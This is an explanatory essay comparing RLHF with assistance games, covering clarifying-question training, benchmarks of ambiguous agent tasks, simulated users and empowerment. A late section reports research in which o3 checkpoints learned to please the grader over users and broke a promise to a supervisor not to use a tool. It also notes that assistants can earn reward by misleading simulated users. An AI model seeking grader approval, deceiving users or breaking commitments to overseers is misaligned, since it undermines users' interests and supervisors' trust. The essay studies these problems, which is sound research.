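P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, applied to a choice between two replies. In the fourth step, the model maximises its average score minus λ times its divergence from the starting model. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

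starting probability × exp(r / λ)

Suppose a user asks for a hot drink, and 70% of raters prefer a reply that brings tea to one that brings coffee. The reward model learns to score tea ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than coffee. If the starting model was equally likely to bring either and λ is 0.1, the best policy favours tea by about 4,800 to 1, so the trained model almost never brings coffee even though 30% of raters preferred it. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, but it has the same optimal policy.

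| | Classic RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | The raters', pooled into one score | Those of the person the assistant is helping |
| When evidence about the reward arrives | Before the final training stage | Throughout the task |
| What the person does | Judges replies from outside | Acts in the same world and can teach |
| What earns reward | A single reply | The whole interaction |

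Scoring each reply on its own discourages an assistant from asking questions. In the earlier tea and coffee example, making tea at once earned 4 on average and asking first earned 9. But suppose a rater sees only the question "tea or coffee?" and gives it 0 because nobody has a drink yet. Training then favours making tea without asking. Training would favour asking first if the rater waited until the drink arrived before giving a score.

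### What training fixes and what a conversation can change

A company can collect new ratings and retrain its model, but a user can't change the reward behind the version they are using. The model can still learn about that user because its replies depend on the whole conversation, just as an assistant's policy in an assistance game depends on the history of play. If someone mentions that they are vegan, a good assistant leaves cheese out of every later recipe, although its weights have not changed.

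Training therefore determines a model's general habits, such as how readily it asks questions or agrees with people, while the conversation supplies evidence about what this user wants now. A model with fixed weights can still learn about a user, provided that training rewarded it for doing so well. AssistanceZero's network, for example, had fixed weights by the time it played with real people, and it still worked out which house each of them was building.

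### Rewarding a question for what happens next

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had raters judge a reply after seeing the turns that followed it, instead of immediately. They used factual questions that annotators had answered differently, for example because "football" means different sports to different people. Each answer stood for a simulated user who expected it. When the model asked a clarifying question, every simulated user replied and received a final answer. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask needless questions.

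The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the expected answers it finds.

| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, after further training on a standard reward model's scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, after further training on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

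The standard reward model, trained on ratings of single replies, helped little and made Llama 3 slightly worse. Judging questions by their results helped all three models.

Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random and 32.8 for always asking.

The scores may also overstate the benefit of asking clarifying questions. Llama 2's result rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous. The simulated user knew the expected answer when replying, and although Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, other replies may have hinted at it. Real users usually ask a factual question because they don't know the answer.

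Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. Their reward for a reply m is

E[ R*(conversation so far, m, later turns; g) ]

where g is the user's goal, which the assistant cannot see, and the average runs over simulated continuations of the conversation. R* adds up success at the task and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text. This is close to the Q value in an assistance game with a fixed model of the person. A question that earns nothing now can score well because of the answer it makes possible.

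Training a small Llama model this way raised its accuracy on hard maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%, and the share of coding tests it passed from 9.3% to 13.0%. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised these scores less, to 12.5% and 11.0%, and made it ask unnecessary questions. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model.

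The trained model also asked too much in some settings. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask, the trained model is better than the original only when more than about a third of a user's questions are ambiguous.

### Ambiguous requests to agents

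An agent that runs code or places orders can do more damage with a wrong guess than a chatbot can. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well models find out what a user wants before starting a task. A simulated user begins with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. After each turn, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, so the list doesn't reveal any information in the conversation.

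Across 14 models, when a model committed itself, the right task was at the top of the ranking 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing tasks. People playing the assistant managed 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61% on the computing tasks, but no model averaged as high as 48% across the three settings.

Some models stopped asking questions too soon; GPT-5.4 typically committed to a choice within about two turns. Others did not learn enough from their questions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine turns but found the right product only 16% of the time. Dai and colleagues score a conversation by adding up to 1.5 for the rank of the right task and subtracting 0.02 per turn. Under this scoring, another question is worth asking if it moves the right task up by even a fifth of a place on average. Further training improved Qwen3.5-9B, but it still did worse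 than people.

Asking the user cannot help when the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a module that retries payments. The request logs show that most timed-out payments have already gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. In the 2016 assistance game the person knows θ, but this user has never thought about double charging. The agent has to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward, and look for more evidence in the project.

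One benchmark has 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from files or experiments. Eight leading models attempted the tasks with complete instructions and with partial ones. With partial instructions, the share of tasks each model completed on its first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share, for example, fell from 64% to 11%.

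Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points. They still relied heavily on the simulated user's complaints. After the first attempt, they fixed 37% to 59% of reported problems by the next submission, but found at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user mentioned them. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, which also included weaker models, 72 failed because the agent mishandled available evidence. In 21 of these, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

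As the tea and coffee example showed, the more harm a mistake could do, the more confident an assistant should be before acting without asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents behave this way, using 69 families of tasks in running computer systems and varying how clearly the instruction named its target and how much damage an error could cause. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and signs of greater potential damage only weakly affected their behaviour.

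These three studies show that a model can be good at a fully described task but poor at working out which task the user has in mind. They do not show how large the problem is now, because none of them reports results for the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Chatbots as players in an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a proposal for training chatbots in an assistance game:

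- The actions are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far.
- θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection, which the assistant cannot see.
- A language model plays the person, perhaps after further training on real chats.
- Another language model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task.

For a coding assistant, θ could instead be a set of tests the code should pass. If the simulated user cannot see some of the tests, the assistant can earn more reward by finding bugs the user would miss. Fooling the user earns no reward, because the judge has access to the real task. Laidlaw and colleagues expect such training to encourage clarifying questions too, especially when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages.

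They left the proposal as future work, but Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) have since tried something close to it in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took users' goals from real conversations and hid them from the assistant. A simulated user who knew the goal chatted with the assistant for up to five turns, and two judges who also knew the goal scored the result. The assistants had only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and their training did not make them keep an explicit belief about the goal or plan ahead, whereas AssistanceZero does both.

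The experiment mainly tested how realistic the simulated user has to be. One version was a general language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on people's messages from real chats. In the table, the first two result columns show judges' scores out of 100, and the last shows how often 283 real people preferred the assistant's reply to the untrained assistant's.

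| Assistant's training partner | Score with role-played user | Score with user model trained on real chats | Preferred by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| User model trained on real chats | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user greatly improved the assistant's performance with that simulated user, but not detectably with real people. Role-played users tend to cooperate and write tidy messages, while real users leave things out and rephrase confusingly. Using a larger model to simulate the user helped when that model was trained on real chats, but not when it was role-playing. This matches the Minecraft result, in which models of the person built without human recordings produced the worst assistants.

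A preference rate of 58% is a modest improvement. The people in this study chose between two replies at every turn, so the result measures which reply they liked at the time more than whether they ended up with the text they wanted. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the gains were largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where a good answer depends less on the user's tastes.

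Related training methods differ in where the reward comes from. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) hides the user's requirements from the assistant and rewards task performance, with a penalty for the number of turns and the length of messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user, which produced better small assistants than using an outside judge and needed much less computation. However, an assistant trained this way might again earn reward by misleading the simulated user, which is the problem the Minecraft researchers wanted to avoid.

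### When training teaches a model to please the grader

Using an outside grader removes the model's reward for fooling the user, but the model may learn to seek the grader's approval instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models do this. A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader when users and grader want the same thing, so the researchers made the model believe that users and grader disagree.

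Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents stating that graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in opposite styles, each using the style that graders reward according to its documents.

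If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model that catered to it might still have been trying to serve users. It could reasonably have treated the grader's taste as evidence of theirs, as an assistant in an assistance game would. But the documents also state that users want the opposite, so a wish to serve users would not explain catering to the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's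 leadership. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change.

The researchers also ran a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing the task" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
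| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so a model that followed its developers' preferences would have broken more promises in the right-hand column. Instead, the late version broke fewer promises in that column by 78 points, and the early version by 16.

The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. These versions of o3 were never released, and the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs themselves, so the percentages do not predict how often a released chatbot would break a promise. The result is still directly relevant to the chatbot recipe. In an assistance game, the shared reward is the person's own, but in training it is whatever the judge awards, so a model can score well by learning about the judge instead of the person.

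### Giving people more options instead of inferring what they want

Another approach avoids rewards for inferred goals altogether. In 2020, Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant could increase a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about different outcomes. In a situation s, empowerment is

max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can reach.

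Suppose a person can reach only the tea. Their empowerment over drinks is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant also puts the coffee within reach, their empowerment rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The assistant has helped both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers without a prior over θ or a model of how preferences lead to choices, so it avoids the errors that come from getting either wrong.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They argue that training on an inferred reward often leads assistants to finish tasks alone when they should leave important decisions to the person. Their method needs only existing text, without ratings. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the resulting assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. People therefore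 accepted roughly a fifth fewer suggestions in total, which implies that the benefit came from fewer interruptions rather than from the assistant doing more of the work.

Empowerment can fail because it counts options regardless of whether anyone wants them. Suppose a person can already reach one drink, and an assistant can bring either coffee or 15 herbal teas. It would bring the teas, even if the person dislikes them all, because 16 reachable drinks give 4 bits of empowerment and two give only 1. The assistant also has no reason to make coffee for someone who wants a cup as they rush out of the door, because making it adds nothing to their choice of drinks. With several people, increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's, as when one housemate gets sole control of the thermostat. Empowerment therefore suits tasks in which the person will make the important choices and the assistant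 knows little about their goals, but it wastes good evidence of what they want when the assistant has it.

### Did the theory make a difference?

Assistance games have had little direct influence on how companies train language models. RLHF, which had become the standard method by 2022, does not model the person as a second player or allow for people who are unsure of their own preferences. A harsh critic might say that the formalism was too hard to apply to large models and produced few usable ideas.

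A survey page titled *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists only five outputs for the research area, and two of them, by Ellis and colleagues and by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, help people without inferring a reward. AssistanceZero showed that a program could handle an enormous number of possible goals, but it did so in Minecraft. The clarifying-question methods work without an explicit prior over the user's preferences, θ. None of the chatbot experiments trains the simulated user to teach the assistant, although such teaching was one of the original theory's main ideas.

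But the problem the theory describes has returned to language-model research. Dai and colleagues define their benchmark as a POMDP with a hidden task. Suh and colleagues cite AssistanceZero when explaining why they hide the user's goal. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which also trains assistants with simulated users, presents cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and CollabLLM as parts of the same background. Theoretical work also continues. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list training assistive AI among the settings their model represents.

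The verdict therefore applies more to the early algorithms than to the problem they addressed. Solving a POMDP exactly isn't feasible for a chatbot, but reinforcement learning on simulated conversations can train a model to ask useful questions without it. Every assistance game also needs an accurate model of the person, which is harder to replace. In the study by Suh and colleagues, all of the measurable benefit for real users depended on having one.
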